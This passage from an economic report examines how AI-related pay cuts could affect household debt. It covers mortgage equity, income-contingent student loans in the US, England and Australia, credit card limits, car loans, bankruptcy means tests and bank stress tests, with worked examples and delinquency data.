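Recent buyers with small down payments have the least equity. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insures loans to people who put down as little as 3.5%. A buyer who puts 3.5% down on a $500,000 home owes $482,500. Selling on the day of purchase would leave them $32,500 short of repaying the loan after selling costs. Two years later, with a 6.5% mortgage and prices rising 1% a year, they would still be about $12,000 short.

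These loans are also the most often delinquent, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's third-quarter rates, which McBride reports. Conventional loans have no government insurance or guarantee, while the Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees VA loans.

| Type of loan | Share delinquent | Change in a year (percentage points) | Change in share seriously late or in foreclosure (percentage points) |
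|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| VA | 5.00% | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| FHA | 11.74% | +0.96 | +1.97 |
| All | 4.42% | +0.43 | +0.51 |

If VA loans are about a tenth of all mortgages, these rates imply that FHA loans are about a sixth of the total and over two fifths of late mortgages. The association's Marina Walsh points to wages growing more slowly than prices, lower savings and the end of pandemic-era relief. Those pressures fall mostly on lower-income households, and there is little sign in the pattern that professionals are struggling.

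Conventional loans still show some strain. Finkelstein (2026), in *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter*, reports that the share of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans 30 to 59 days late rose by 0.13 percentage points in the spring. Delinquency was also higher than a year earlier for most types of mortgage that investors hold without a government-backed guarantee. Mortgages without that guarantee include most non-qualified mortgages, which fall outside the federal standard for safe lending, often because the borrower proves income with bank statements instead of pay slips. Many non-qualified borrowers are self-employed. Freelance designers, translators and consultants could be among the first to lose work to AI, and most of them cannot claim ordinary unemployment benefits.

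The position in 2026 is stronger than it was before the last crash in most ways, though not in the delinquency rate itself.

| | 2006 and after | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage Bankers Association delinquency rate | About 4.4% in mid-2006 | 4.42% |
| Lending to people with poor credit | About a fifth of new mortgages in 2006 were subprime | Almost none to people with scores below 620 |
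| Underwater borrowers | One in four after prices fell | 2% |

Mortgage borrowers in mid-2006 were late on payments about as often as they are now, and owners as a group also had a great deal of equity. National house prices then fell by about a quarter, which the low delinquency rate had not predicted. The stronger reason for confidence now is that lenders have since favored borrowers with good credit, although McBride notes that credit scores slipped slightly in the third quarter, by six points at the 25th percentile of new loans.

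Low payments and plenty of equity are the two cushions that matter after a pay cut, and they usually go together. Owners who bought or refinanced before 2022 often have both, while those who bought later, at rates of 6% or 7% and often when local prices were near their peak, are more likely to have neither.

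## What happens to student loans when a degree earns less?

A homeowner whose pay has fallen can usually sell the house and repay the mortgage, but a graduate can't sell a degree, and a lender can't repossess it. Student loans are therefore the household debt most directly tied to human capital, because only the borrower's future earnings back them. In the United States, bankruptcy courts cancel student debt only for people who prove that repaying it would cause "undue hardship". When a borrower defaults on a federal loan, the government can take up to 15% of their disposable pay without suing, and it can keep their tax refunds.

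If a degree loses value, the loan's terms largely determine who bears the loss. With fixed payments, the graduate bears it until they default. Borrowers with income-contingent loans pay a set share of their income, and nothing when it is low, so the lender, nearly always a government, collects less when their pay falls.

### Selling a share of future pay

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Role of Government in Education* (1955) that fixed loans are a poor way to finance training. Some students will earn too little to repay, so a lender must charge all of them a high rate to cover its losses. Friedman suggested that students instead raise money by selling shares, as companies with uncertain prospects do. An investor would pay for the training and take a fraction of the student's later earnings, gaining on some students and losing on others. He conceded that this was economically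 equivalent to "partial slavery", but saw no legal obstacle to it.

Friedman also expected private investors to struggle with the cost of tracking people's incomes for decades, so he proposed a government version. For every $1,000 it advanced, the student would pay x% of any annual earnings above y dollars, along with their income tax. He would have set y at roughly what the student could have earned without the training, and x high enough for the scheme to cover its costs. English and Australian student loans now use almost the same formula, but payments stop once the borrower has repaid the debt. As a result, taxpayers cover the shortfall from low earners, which high earners would have covered under Friedman's plan.

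Private income-linked student financing has a poor record. In 1971 Yale University began lending to students who agreed to pay 0.4% of their annual income for each $1,000 borrowed until their class had repaid its joint debt. High earners could buy out early and some low earners stopped paying, which left the rest paying for longer. Yale closed the scheme to new students in 1978 and eventually wrote off the remaining debt. Purdue University began offering income-share agreements in 2016, charging English majors a higher percentage of their income than chemical engineering majors, and stopped in 2022.

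BloomTech, a coding school once called Lambda School, typically took 17% of a graduate's pay for two years, up to $30,000. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that it had misled students about the cost and how many graduates found jobs, and banned it from consumer lending.

*Opportunity Unraveled* (Daniel Herbst and Nathaniel Hendren, 2024) gives a deeper reason for the failures, which is that students know more about their own prospects than a funder can find out. Suppose a funder offers $10,000 each to equal numbers of students who will earn $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 a year for the next ten years. Ignoring interest, it breaks even by taking 1.67% of everyone's pay over that time. The highest earners would then pay back $13,300 and the lowest $6,700. If the highest earners know who they are, they will borrow elsewhere, and the funder must raise its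 share to 2%. The middle group would now pay $12,000, so they leave too. Only the lowest earners remain, and they gain nothing because the funder must now take 2.5%, which adds up to the full $10,000.

Real students are less certain than that, and many would pay something for insurance against a poor salary. Herbst and Hendren used a federal survey that asked new college students what they expected to earn and followed them for about five years. The expectations predicted later earnings even among students with similar observable characteristics. They estimate that an investor could break even only if a typical student expected to pay back $1.64 for every dollar received, and that students would not accept those terms. The estimate comes from survey answers because there was almost no private market to observe, and cheap federal loans would have kept any such market small regardless.

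AI creates a different problem for investors who fund students. If all programmers' pay falls together, investors can't spread the loss across programmers. The student has no information advantage, because neither side knows what programmers will earn in 2035.

### The current rules in three countries

Edfinancial, a federal loan servicer, sets out the rules of the US Repayment Assistance Plan, which opened in July 2026. Plan 5 covers English students who started university in 2023 or later. Most of its first borrowers will begin repaying in April 2027, according to *Plan 5 student loan repayments start* (Coles, 2026). The Australian rates are for the 2026–27 tax year and come from the Australian Taxation Office's *About minimum compulsory repayment income and rates*.

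| | US Repayment Assistance Plan | English Plan 5 | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1% to 10% of all income, minus $50 a month per dependant; at least $10 a month | 9% of income above £25,000 | 15 cents per dollar above A$69,528; 17 cents above A$129,717; 10% of all income from A$186,051 |
| Do the income bands rise? | No, the law fixes them in dollars | Yes, with retail prices from 2027 | Yes, with average weekly earnings |
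| Interest | Government waives whatever an on-time payment doesn't cover | Matches retail price inflation, 4.1% from September 2026 | Debt rises with living costs |
| Remaining debt cancelled | After 360 qualifying monthly payments | After 40 years | No time limit |

England's Plan 5 repayment threshold will rise to £26,025 in April 2027, according to EconoTimes' *England Raises Plan 5 Student Loan Repayment Threshold to £26,025* (2026). The 4.1% rise matches the interest rate, so after inflation a Plan 5 debt falls only by what the graduate repays.

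Americans can also choose fixed payments. The Tiered Standard plan spreads the loan over 10, 15, 20 or 25 years, depending on how much the borrower owes. The U.S. Department of Education's *Fact Sheet* gives the example of a $30,000 loan repaid at $262 a month for 15 years.

### What a threshold does to a pay cut

A Plan 5 graduate earning £40,000 is £15,000 above the threshold and pays 9% of that, or £1,350 a year. After a 25% pay cut they earn £30,000 and pay 9% of £5,000, or £450. Pay has fallen by a quarter and the repayment by two thirds. For pay of y, a threshold of T and a pay cut of c (as a share of pay), the repayment falls by

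c × y / (y − T)

as long as the new pay is still above T. For this graduate, y / (y − T) is 40,000 / 15,000, or 2.67, and 2.67 × 25% is 67%. The multiplier is largest for people just above the threshold. A graduate on £30,000 stops paying altogether after a cut of 17%, while a 25% cut lowers the repayment of someone on £60,000 by 43%.

The American plan instead applies its percentage to a borrower's whole income. Someone with an adjusted gross income of $60,000 and no dependants pays 5%, or $3,000 a year. If that income falls 25% to $45,000, the rate drops to 4% and the payment to $1,800.

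| Loan | Pay before a 25% cut | Yearly payment before | Yearly payment after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fixed plan, $30,000 debt | $60,000 | $3,144 | $3,144 | None |
| US Repayment Assistance Plan | $60,000 | $3,000 | $1,800 | 40% |
| English Plan 5 | £40,000 | £1,350 | £450 | 67% |
| Australia | A$100,000 | A$4,571 | A$821 | 82% |

Australia's figure would have been much lower two years ago. Until 2024–25 its borrowers also paid a percentage of their whole income, 5.5% at A$100,000 and 3.5% at A$75,000, so the same pay cut would have reduced repayments by 52%. The Australian Taxation Office's *Study and training loans* explains that most people's repayments fell when the government began charging only income above the threshold. The change also made the government's receipts more sensitive to graduates' pay.

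The American income bands create odd jumps in loan payments. A borrower earning exactly $100,000 pays 9%, or $9,000, and one more dollar of income raises the bill to $10,000. Someone whose pay falls from $101,000 to $100,000 ends up slightly better off, because their loan payments fall by $1,100. Inflation will also push people into higher bands even if their pay buys no more than before, so a decade of flat real wages, as in the Slow illustration, would still raise the share of income that American graduates owe.

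These loans make up for very little of a graduate's lost income. When the English graduate's pay falls by £10,000, the repayment falls by £900. The lower repayment keeps the debt from forcing them into default, which is an important protection, but it barely helps them pay the rent.

Payments also adjust faster in England than in the United States. English employers deduct repayments from wages, so a pay cut automatically lowers the next deduction. An American borrower has to choose an income-based plan, then either let the government use their tax return or send proof of lower pay. Borrowers who have just lost a job and have never dealt with their loan servicer are likely to miss a payment or two before they do this.

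The American plan also excludes some of the people whose earnings AI threatens most directly. Parents who take out new federal loans for their children's education can repay them only on the fixed plan, according to *The Future of Federal Loan Repayment* (Hardy, Battelini and colleagues, 2026). A 50-year-old accountant with such a loan would owe the same amount each month after losing their job. Displaced workers who borrow to retrain are less restricted, but one new federal loan disqualifies them from the older income-based plans, and they have to move their existing loans to the same plan as the new one.

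### When a whole cohort earns less

Suppose that 100 Plan 5 borrowers each owe £45,800, the average balance that the Department for Education forecasts for students who started in 2025–26. Of these borrowers, 20 earn £22,000, 25 earn £30,000, 35 earn £40,000, 15 earn £55,000 and 5 earn £80,000, all in today's money and for the full 40-year repayment term. This is a crude picture of a career, but 55 of the borrowers clear their debts, the same proportion as in the Department for Education's *Student loan forecasts for England*. The government gets back 65% of what this cohort owes.

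| Pay cut for everyone | Repaid in the first year | Share of the £4.58 million debt ever repaid | Amount the state writes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £123,750 | 65% | £1.61 million |
| 10% | £93,400 | 54% | £2.10 million |
| 25% | £53,400 | 34% | £3.03 million |

A 10% cut in graduate earnings reduces the first year's repayments by a quarter, and a 25% cut reduces them by more than half. The lifetime loss is smaller, because graduates on £55,000 or more still repay in full, but more slowly. Most of the loss comes from middle earners. A graduate on £40,000 repays everything in 34 years. After a 10% cut, to £36,000, the same graduate still owes £6,200 when the state cancels the debt at 40 years. After a 25% cut, to £30,000, the state cancels £27,800.

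With the 25% cut, these graduates lose about £954,000 of pay a year between them, and their repayments fall by £70,000. On an ordinary fixed loan they would still owe that £70,000, and the lender would lose money only if some of them defaulted. An income-contingent scheme moves the loss to the taxpayer immediately, without any defaults. The fall in pay would also cut income tax receipts, leaving the government with less money to cover the loss.

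The government values student loans in England at what it expects to collect, in many cases using earnings forecasts that run to 2072, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Education accounts 2024-25*. If officials decided that AI would permanently lower graduate pay, they would have to write down the loans in the next accounts, decades before cancelling any debt.

Large write-downs are already happening. English borrowers owed £293.2 billion in March 2026, which the government valued at £165.8 billion, or 57p in the pound, down from 60p a year earlier and 68p in 2023. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Inflation is papering over a £6.4bn hole in the student loan book* that expected recovery on Plan 5 loans fell from 78p to 66p in the pound in a single year. If a 10% pay cut reduced the value of the whole book by the same proportion as in the 100-person cohort, the loss would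 be about £27 billion. This estimate is very rough because most of the debt is on older loans with different terms.

None of the recent losses on student loans is good evidence that AI is lowering graduates' earnings. Dickinson (2026) points out in *Student loans give the rich a no-claims bonus* that a weaker earnings outlook took £6.4 billion off the value of the English loans last year, but corrections to the forecasting model, including bug fixes, took off £4.2 billion. The Treasury also raised the rate at which it discounts future repayments, which explains much of the increase in write-offs on new loans. Wales booked a £2.47 billion loss after it adopted the English model, as its earlier forecasts of repayments had been about twice the actual amounts. Officials had overestimated graduates' earnings for years before ChatGPT was released.

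The reported loss for England was only £30 million because inflation offset the rest. Inflation raises cash pay, but the government has frozen the repayment threshold on loans from 2012 to 2022 at £29,385 until 2030, so graduates repay more without being any better off. Governments have repeatedly passed part of their losses back to borrowers through freezes like this. Graduates who count on the insurance in an income-contingent loan are therefore also trusting future ministers not to change its terms.

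### Why American delinquency is so high

At the end of September 2026, 10.9% of American student debt, about $180 billion, was at least 90 days late or in default. The rate was 9.4% a year earlier, and it had been under 1% while the federal government let borrowers skip payments during the pandemic.

The timing of that jump is due to a change in government reporting. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for a year the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. When reporting restarted in early 2025, loans that had gone unpaid for months appeared all at once. Derby also ties the continuing stress to the return of payments.

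The New York Fed's figure for newly late loans covers a full year, so it doesn't show each quarter separately. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a rough quarterly estimate, assuming that the few loans that became late in 2024 were spread evenly across the year. The last yearly figure comes from Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, and the rest come from the New York Fed.

| Quarter | Became 90+ days late over the past year | Estimate for that quarter alone |
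|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.70% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 8.04% | 7.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 12.88% | 5.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 14.26% | 1.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 16.19% | 2.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.86% | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 7.83% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 7.72% | 1.4% |

Most of the surge in student loan delinquency came in the first half of 2025. Since then, between 1.4% and 2.2% of balances have become delinquent each quarter, with no upward trend, even though AI tools have improved greatly. The total delinquent share keeps rising because defaulted loans stay on credit reports. That share was about 11% at the end of 2019, so delinquency has roughly returned to its pre-pandemic level.

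This doesn't prove that AI has had no effect, because any effect would be slow to appear in the data. New graduates have a six-month grace period before their first payment, so someone who finished in May 2026 could not be 90 days late until early 2027. Graduates who can't find work, for whom the evidence of harm from AI is strongest, can also move to the income-based plan and stay current by paying $10 a month. The cost then falls on the federal budget. In the Education Department's own example, a borrower with $35,000 of debt and $45,000 of income pays $150 a month, and the government waives $40 of interest and adds $50 towards the balance. If that borrower lost their job and paid $10, the government would forgo about $180 of interest every month, and credit bureaus would record a loan in good standing.

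People could easily mistake a rise in late student loans in early 2027 for an effect of AI. In March 2026 a court ended the SAVE plan, an earlier and more generous income-based plan that the courts had already blocked. Edfinancial says that borrowers would get notices between July 1 and August 15 and have 90 days to pick another plan. Many of them had made no payments since the summer of 2024. Those who fail to restart payments would become 90 days late in the first months of 2027, at about the same time as the first unemployed graduates of 2026. Attributing a rise to AI would first require a breakdown of late loans by borrowers' age and type of plan.

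### Caps on graduate borrowing

The 2025 law that created the new repayment plans also limits how much the government will lend. Graduate students could previously borrow the full cost of their course. From July 2026, new graduate students can borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, while those in professional fields such as law and medicine can borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Farrington cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimate that the caps could leave nearly one in three borrowers short of money.

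Sallie Mae, the largest private student lender, told investors in 2025 that the changes could bring it up to $5 billion of extra lending a year. Payments on its loans don't fall with income, so a student who borrows $100,000 from the government and $40,000 privately is insured against low pay only on the government loan. Private lenders also often ask for a co-signer, usually a parent, who must pay if the student doesn't. This protects the lender well against one graduate's bad luck, but much less if AI lowers the pay of both a young lawyer and a parent who works in an office.

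The caps could limit the taxpayer's losses on expensive degrees whose value falls. They also expose students to private lenders, who can respond when a degree loses value. Federal loans charge the same rate whatever the subject, but a private lender can consider the course and the university when setting a rate or refusing a loan. If starting salaries for new lawyers dropped, private loans for law school would probably become more expensive or disappear within a year or two, as the theory of borrowing against earnings predicts.

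Federal lending will respond to pay as well, though more slowly. Under the same law, a degree programme loses access to federal loans if, in two out of three years, its graduates' median earnings are below those of comparable workers without the degree. If pay in one field collapsed, its weaker programmes could lose access. If AI lowered pay for people without degrees by just as much, the benchmark would fall too, and no programme would lose access as a result.

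### Fewer computing students

Students have adjusted faster than any of these rules. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). The fall over two years was 18%, so the decline has accelerated. Graduate computing enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, which suggests that students are changing subject rather than giving up on college.

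Fear of AI is a plausible reason for the fall in computing enrollment, but the figures can't separate its effect from other causes. Technology companies had already cut back hiring when interest rates rose. Many graduate computing students come from abroad, so tighter visa rules probably explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrollment.

The shift away from computing reduces the amount of new debt that depends on programmers' pay. It doesn't help with the loans of people who have already graduated, and it may move the risk to less obvious fields. A student who leaves computing for accounting or marketing is still entering an occupation where AI can do much of the work. Nursing is probably safer, though it often pays less than programming did when the older loans were made.

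Students also left computing after the dot-com crash. The number of computing degrees American universities awarded each year fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009, and those who stayed graduated into a decade of strong demand. If demand for programmers recovers again, graduates from today's smaller classes will be scarce and well paid, and their loans will be among the safest. If AI has permanently replaced much of the work, the students who left will have avoided debts they could not repay. Students and lenders have to decide now, several years before they know what graduates will earn.

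## How would credit cards, car loans and other consumer credit respond?

Workers whose pay falls permanently will probably miss card payments before mortgage payments, and card issuers recover far less after a default than mortgage lenders do. But many well-paid workers have large unused card limits, which could help cover their expenses for a year or two. Their defaults would then come later and on bigger balances. The people falling behind on cards and car loans in late 2026 are mostly lower-income borrowers, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

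### What lenders can change and what they can seize

Card issuers can cut unused limits and raise the rate on new purchases. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 requires 45 days' notice of a rate increase and generally protects existing balances from it until the customer is 60 days late. Most car loans have fixed rates, so a lender that expects more defaults can change its terms only on new loans.

Car lenders have collateral, but it loses value quickly. Suppose a buyer borrows the full $40,000 price of a car for six years at 7%, paying $682 a month. After two years the buyer still owes about $28,500, but the car has lost 40% of its value and is worth $24,000. If the lender repossesses the car, sells it at auction for 15% less than that and spends $1,500 on the repossession and sale, it recovers $18,900 and loses about a third of the balance.

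| | Mortgage | Car loan | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender can change after lending | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | The unused limit and the rate on new purchases |
| What it can seize | The house, after months or years | The car, often within two or three months | Nothing without suing |
| Loss given default in these examples | 5% | 34% | 85% |
| Effect of Chapter 7 bankruptcy | The borrower must keep paying or lose the house | The borrower must keep paying or lose the car | Usually cancels the debt |

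### When a professional can go bankrupt

Americans have two main kinds of personal bankruptcy. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells any property the law doesn't protect to pay creditors. The court then cancels most remaining unsecured debt, usually within about four months of filing. Under Chapter 13, filers keep their property and pay creditors out of their income for three to five years, and then the court cancels most of what is left. Chapter 13 lets a homeowner catch up on missed mortgage payments, but it requires a regular income.

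Since 2005, an income test has limited who can use Chapter 7. The test compares the filer's average income over the six months before filing, converted to a yearly figure, with the median for households of the same size in the state. Anyone at or below the median passes. Those above it subtract taxes, secured loan payments and allowances for living costs. If more than $17,150 remains over five years, the court presumes that the filing is an abuse, and the filer usually has to use Chapter 13 or stay out of bankruptcy. If less than $10,275 remains, the filer passes. Between those amounts, the result depends on how much the filer owes.

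Suppose the example household owes $60,000 in unsecured debt instead of $8,000, and the median income for a household of its size in its state is $100,000. Its living costs of $3,500 a month stand in for the allowances.

| | On $120,000 | On $84,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income compared with the median | Above | Below |
| Left each month after tax, mortgage and living costs | $1,472 | Nothing; it is $628 short |
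| Left over five years | $88,320 | Nothing |
| Can it use Chapter 7? | Normally no | Yes |
| What creditors could collect from its income under Chapter 13 | All $60,000, in under four years | Nothing |

Four months after the pay cut, the household's six-month average income would be low enough for it to pass the bankruptcy means test. The court would then cancel debt that it could previously have made the household repay in full.

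The test does not distinguish a lasting loss of income from a short one. A programmer who has been out of work for two months might pass even with a good job starting soon, although a judge can still dismiss a case that looks abusive. If AI lowered pay across a state, the median would eventually fall too, so workers whose pay had fallen in step with everyone else's would find it no easier to qualify.

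Bankruptcy would do little to help the household with its mortgage. Even with its card debt wiped out, it would still be $628 short every month and might lose the home. In many states, a trustee could also sell the house to repay creditors from the equity, though Texas and Florida protect nearly all the equity in most family homes.

Most people who can't pay their cards don't file for bankruptcy. *The Effects of Macroeconomic Shocks* (Athreya, Mather and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 15% of people are at least 30 days late on a card at some point in a year, while fewer than 0.5% of households file for bankruptcy. According to the New York Fed, about 137,000 people had a new bankruptcy on their credit reports in the second quarter of 2026.

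### Cards as insurance against job loss

Americans can usually still borrow after losing a job, as section four noted. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips, 2024) attributes this to credit card terms, which issuers set while the customer has a job and don't change after a layoff. But in the models in section three, lenders reprice debt every period, so credit becomes expensive when a household needs it.

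Cardholders pay for this protection through higher interest rates. People who expect to lose their jobs have the most reason to seek a large limit, which could make the market fail. In a 2018 draft, Braxton and colleagues argue that it survives because credit bureaus tell issuers what customers owe elsewhere and because the lending relationship usually begins long before the job loss.

People who have already reached their credit limits can still free up money by defaulting. If minimum monthly payments are 2.5% of the balance, a household that stops making them on $60,000 of card debt has $1,500 more a month to live on.

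Credit only supplements public support. In their working paper, Braxton and colleagues calculate that Americans' access to credit would justify lowering unemployment benefits only slightly, from 41.2% of former pay to 38.3%. In a discussion of the paper, Akey (2022) points out that unemployment insurance helps banks lend more efficiently, so the two partly depend on each other.

Borrowing through a job loss works best when the old salary returns. Suppose the example household has card limits totaling $40,000, already owes the original $8,000, and goes six months without wages. As in section five, it has $20,000 in savings and falls $4,230 short each month, so it needs to put about another $5,400 on its cards. If it then returns to full pay, it can repay that in about five months.

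If the household's new job pays $84,000, its balance of about $13,400 keeps growing because the pay doesn't cover the mortgage and living costs. At 21% interest, the household reaches its limit in about two years, perhaps without ever missing a payment. If it then defaults and collectors recover 15 cents on the dollar, the issuers lose $34,000. They would have lost $6,800 if it had defaulted on the day it lost the job.

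### If many cardholders need their limits at once

A group of 1,000 households like this one would owe $8 million on their cards and could borrow another $32 million. If all of them were in exposed occupations, 150 would be displaced under the Sharp illustration. If those 150 used up their limits and then defaulted, the issuers would lose $5.1 million, compared with $1 million if they had defaulted at the outset. Before the defaults, the group's card balances could rise by as much as 60% while customers were still paying on time.

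An issuer that knew its customers' occupations could avoid most of that loss by cutting the limits of all 1,000 households. But the 850 households that kept their jobs would lose $27 million of unused credit, and some displaced households that needed only $5,400 to get by until their next job would default instead. Federal law against credit discrimination covers race, sex and age, among other things, but not occupation, so it doesn't directly prohibit such a cut.

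Issuers also have a reason to cut limits before their competitors do. A household in trouble often charges groceries to one card so it has cash to pay another, and the issuer that waits longest to cut its limit ends up with most of the debt.

Card issuers behaved differently in the last two recessions. Total card limits in the United States fell from about $3.7 trillion in 2008 to about $2.7 trillion in 2010. Some of the drop came from customers closing accounts and issuers closing defaulted accounts, but issuers also cut the limits of people who were paying on time. American Express told some customers it had lowered their limits partly because other people who used the same shops had repaid badly. In 2020 total limits fell by only a few percent, and government payments kept most borrowers from defaulting.

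This history is compatible with the finding that limits don't respond to layoffs. Issuers rarely learn that an individual customer has lost a job, but they do know when there is a recession. Card limits therefore insure people best against losses that few others share. If a technology shock went unnoticed at first, issuers would leave limits in place for longer than in a recession and lose more. Once they recognised the shock, they might withdraw credit from everyone in the affected occupations.

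For now, credit card limits are growing. They rose by $115 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Card Limits Climb $115 Billion as Delinquencies Ease* (2026), while balances rose by $22 billion, so Americans gained roughly $93 billion of unused credit. EMARKETER's *Credit card delinquencies are at levels not seen since the Great Recession* reports that banks tightened standards in July and that issuers are competing harder for affluent customers. Many of those customers probably work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

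### Which bill goes unpaid first

Households that can't pay every bill tend to skip the one that would hurt least to miss. Lenders long assumed that people would pay the mortgage first, then the car loan and then the credit cards, because losing a home or the car that gets them to work is worse than losing a card.

That order changed around 2008, when it became more common to be late on a mortgage and current on cards than the reverse. House prices had fallen, so many owners had no equity to protect, and foreclosure took months or years. A working card let them buy food and petrol. Borrowers still gave car loans high priority, since a lender can repossess a car quickly. The old order returned as house prices recovered. During the pandemic, forbearance let millions of people pause their mortgage and student loan payments without being recorded as late, so delinquency rates from that time are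 a poor guide to which debts people put first.

Home ownership affects card lending for the same reason. In the model that Athreya and colleagues use, owners can borrow against the house or skip mortgage payments to keep up with their card debt. Card lenders therefore offer owners better rates than renters get, and mortgage lenders take on some of the risk.

Derby reports that in the third quarter of 2026, more mortgages and car loans became newly late, while fewer card balances and student loans became seriously late. These figures don't establish another reversal, because rates for each type of loan can't show which bill a particular household skipped, and the changes mostly involve different people. In a March presentation, the New York Fed (2026) found mortgage delinquency rising fastest in lower-income areas and in regions with weakening job markets.

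If AI lowers pay but house prices hold, displaced professionals with home equity will probably default on their credit cards first and try to keep or sell the house. In a city where prices have fallen far enough to erase that equity, they could default on the mortgage first, as many borrowers did in 2008.

### Cards and car loans in late 2026

Card debt grew by $52 billion in the year to September. Bragg reports that 6.9% of balances became seriously delinquent over the past year, down slightly but still above the pre-pandemic rate of 5.2%.

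The share of card debt at least 90 days late rose from 7.6% in late 2022 to 12.8% in early 2026, but most of the rise comes from written-off debts (see section one). Issuers usually write off a balance after four to six months of missed payments. The New York Fed's *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026) finds that by 2024 lenders were still reporting 80% of written-off card debts a year after the write-off, compared with about 40% between 2004 and 2012. Excluding written-off debts, the rate has been stable since 2024. More than 23 million Americans still have a written-off card debt on their credit report.

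*A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, 2026), by the same New York Fed team, examines why poorer neighbourhoods have fallen further behind on card payments. It sorts cardholders by the average income of their zip code and cards by year of issue. The share of new credit limits going to the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods rose by nearly two percentage points early in the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026). The median credit score when cards were issued fell from 699 in 2017–19 to 688 in 2020–22, even though relief programmes were raising scores generally.

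Cards issued in 2020–22 accounted for much of the new serious delinquency in 2023 and early 2024. Lee and colleagues think economic conditions, such as higher prices and interest rates and the end of pandemic support, explain most of the overall rise in delinquency. Delinquency on the 2020–22 cards is now declining, and they expect further improvement if the economy avoids a shock.

Car lending has loosened more recently. Ni (2026), in *New auto-loan volumes rise as credit standards weaken*, reports that new car loans reached a record $211 billion in the second quarter and that delinquencies rose as lower-income borrowers struggled. The median credit score on new loans fell by seven points that quarter. Late payments are also more common in poorer neighbourhoods. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Is Household Financial Health Improving?*, borrowers had a late car loan in 3% of the quarters studied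 in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, 1.6% in middle-income ones and 0.9% in high-income ones.

AI appears to have caused little of this. Card delinquency began rising in 2022, and it rose most steeply in places where few people have highly paid office jobs. Borrowers under 30 now have the highest rate of new serious card delinquency, which might be consistent with the drop in entry-level hiring, but young borrowers usually have little savings and short credit records anyway. There are also some signs of strain among higher-income borrowers. Card delinquency is above its pre-pandemic level in all four neighbourhood income groups, and Moise (2026), in *Americans With Higher Incomes Are Starting to Fall Behind on Payments*, reported in February that stress was spreading beyond the poorest borrowers.

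### Who would be hit hardest

Financial distress tends to persist. Athreya and colleagues count people as distressed if they are at least 30 days late on a card at any point in a year. Someone in distress today has about a 40% chance of being in distress four years from now, roughly twice the average. Sex, race and education together explain less than a tenth of the variation in who is in distress, and financial literacy doesn't explain it either. Their model reproduces the persistence by assuming that some people are less patient than others, though they regard impatience as a stand-in for pressures they can't observe.

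People in distressed areas also took larger losses in the last two recessions. After 2006, house prices fell most where distress was already high. In December 2020, about 25% of people in the most distressed fifth of zip codes had lost at least half their earnings since February, compared with 15% in the least distressed fifth. Job losses from AI could follow a different pattern, since AI does office work better than the restaurant and hotel work that the pandemic stopped.

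But the same percentage loss of income hurts financially distressed households more. *Household Financial Distress and the Burden of “Aggregate” Shocks* (Athreya, Mather and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier version of the model to simulate an 8% fall in everyone's income. Spending fell by 2.8% in the least distressed areas and 4.2% in the most distressed. A modest AI shock to lower-paid workers could therefore cause more hardship than a larger one to professionals.

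The workers most at risk are probably those in exposed jobs, such as call-centre staff and clerks, who already have little credit left. Suppose a clerk has $500 left on a $5,000 card limit and loses the job in the same month as the example household.

| | Clerk | Example household |
|---|---|---|
| Owed on cards | $4,500 | $8,000 |
| Unused limit | $500 | $32,000 |
| Likely first response | Misses payments within weeks | Spends savings, then borrows |
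| Issuers' loss after a default at the full limit | $4,250 | $34,000 |

Lower-income workers who aren't exposed to AI could also lose pay. EMARKETER cites a Bank of America Institute estimate that the top tenth of consumers by income account for as much discretionary spending as the bottom 70% of households. If worried professionals ate out less and put off holidays, waiters and hotel staff would lose hours.

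A professional who defaults at the full credit limit would cost issuers as much as eight clerks who default, but the clerks would default first. The early signs of damage from AI might therefore be small unpaid balances in low-income neighbourhoods, where they would be hard to notice because delinquency is already high.

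## Could lenders withstand losses that hit many borrowers at once?

Large American banks could probably survive a wave of AI-related defaults, but the companies that guarantee mortgages might need public money if the defaults came with a deep recession. Some of the defaults would be on loans that banks treat as their safest and therefore hold little capital against. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

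### Safe borrowers in exposed jobs

In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) built a stress test, an estimate of losses under bad conditions, that accounts for AI's effect on each borrower. They applied it to a set of invented loans that resembles the French mortgage market. Scoring models rate people with steady jobs and high incomes as safe, but these people also tend to do work that AI can do, so the safest class of borrowers is the most exposed. As AI adoption increases in the test, the capital that banks must hold rises six times more for the safest class than for the riskiest.

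France is a good place to look for this problem because its lenders rely heavily on borrowers' pay. National rules generally cap loan payments at 35% of income, and banks prefer applicants with permanent contracts. Those contracts make dismissal slow and costly, so French borrowers might lose their earnings more gradually than Americans.

The loans in a synthetic portfolio are invented, so they have no real repayment records. The test can show how capital requirements would change if exposure to AI led to job losses and lower pay, but not whether exposure has those effects. Matching the loans to market totals also doesn't establish how occupation, savings and a partner's job are related in real households. If exposed borrowers have more savings or better-paid partners than others with the same credit score, the real increase in risk would be smaller than the test suggests.

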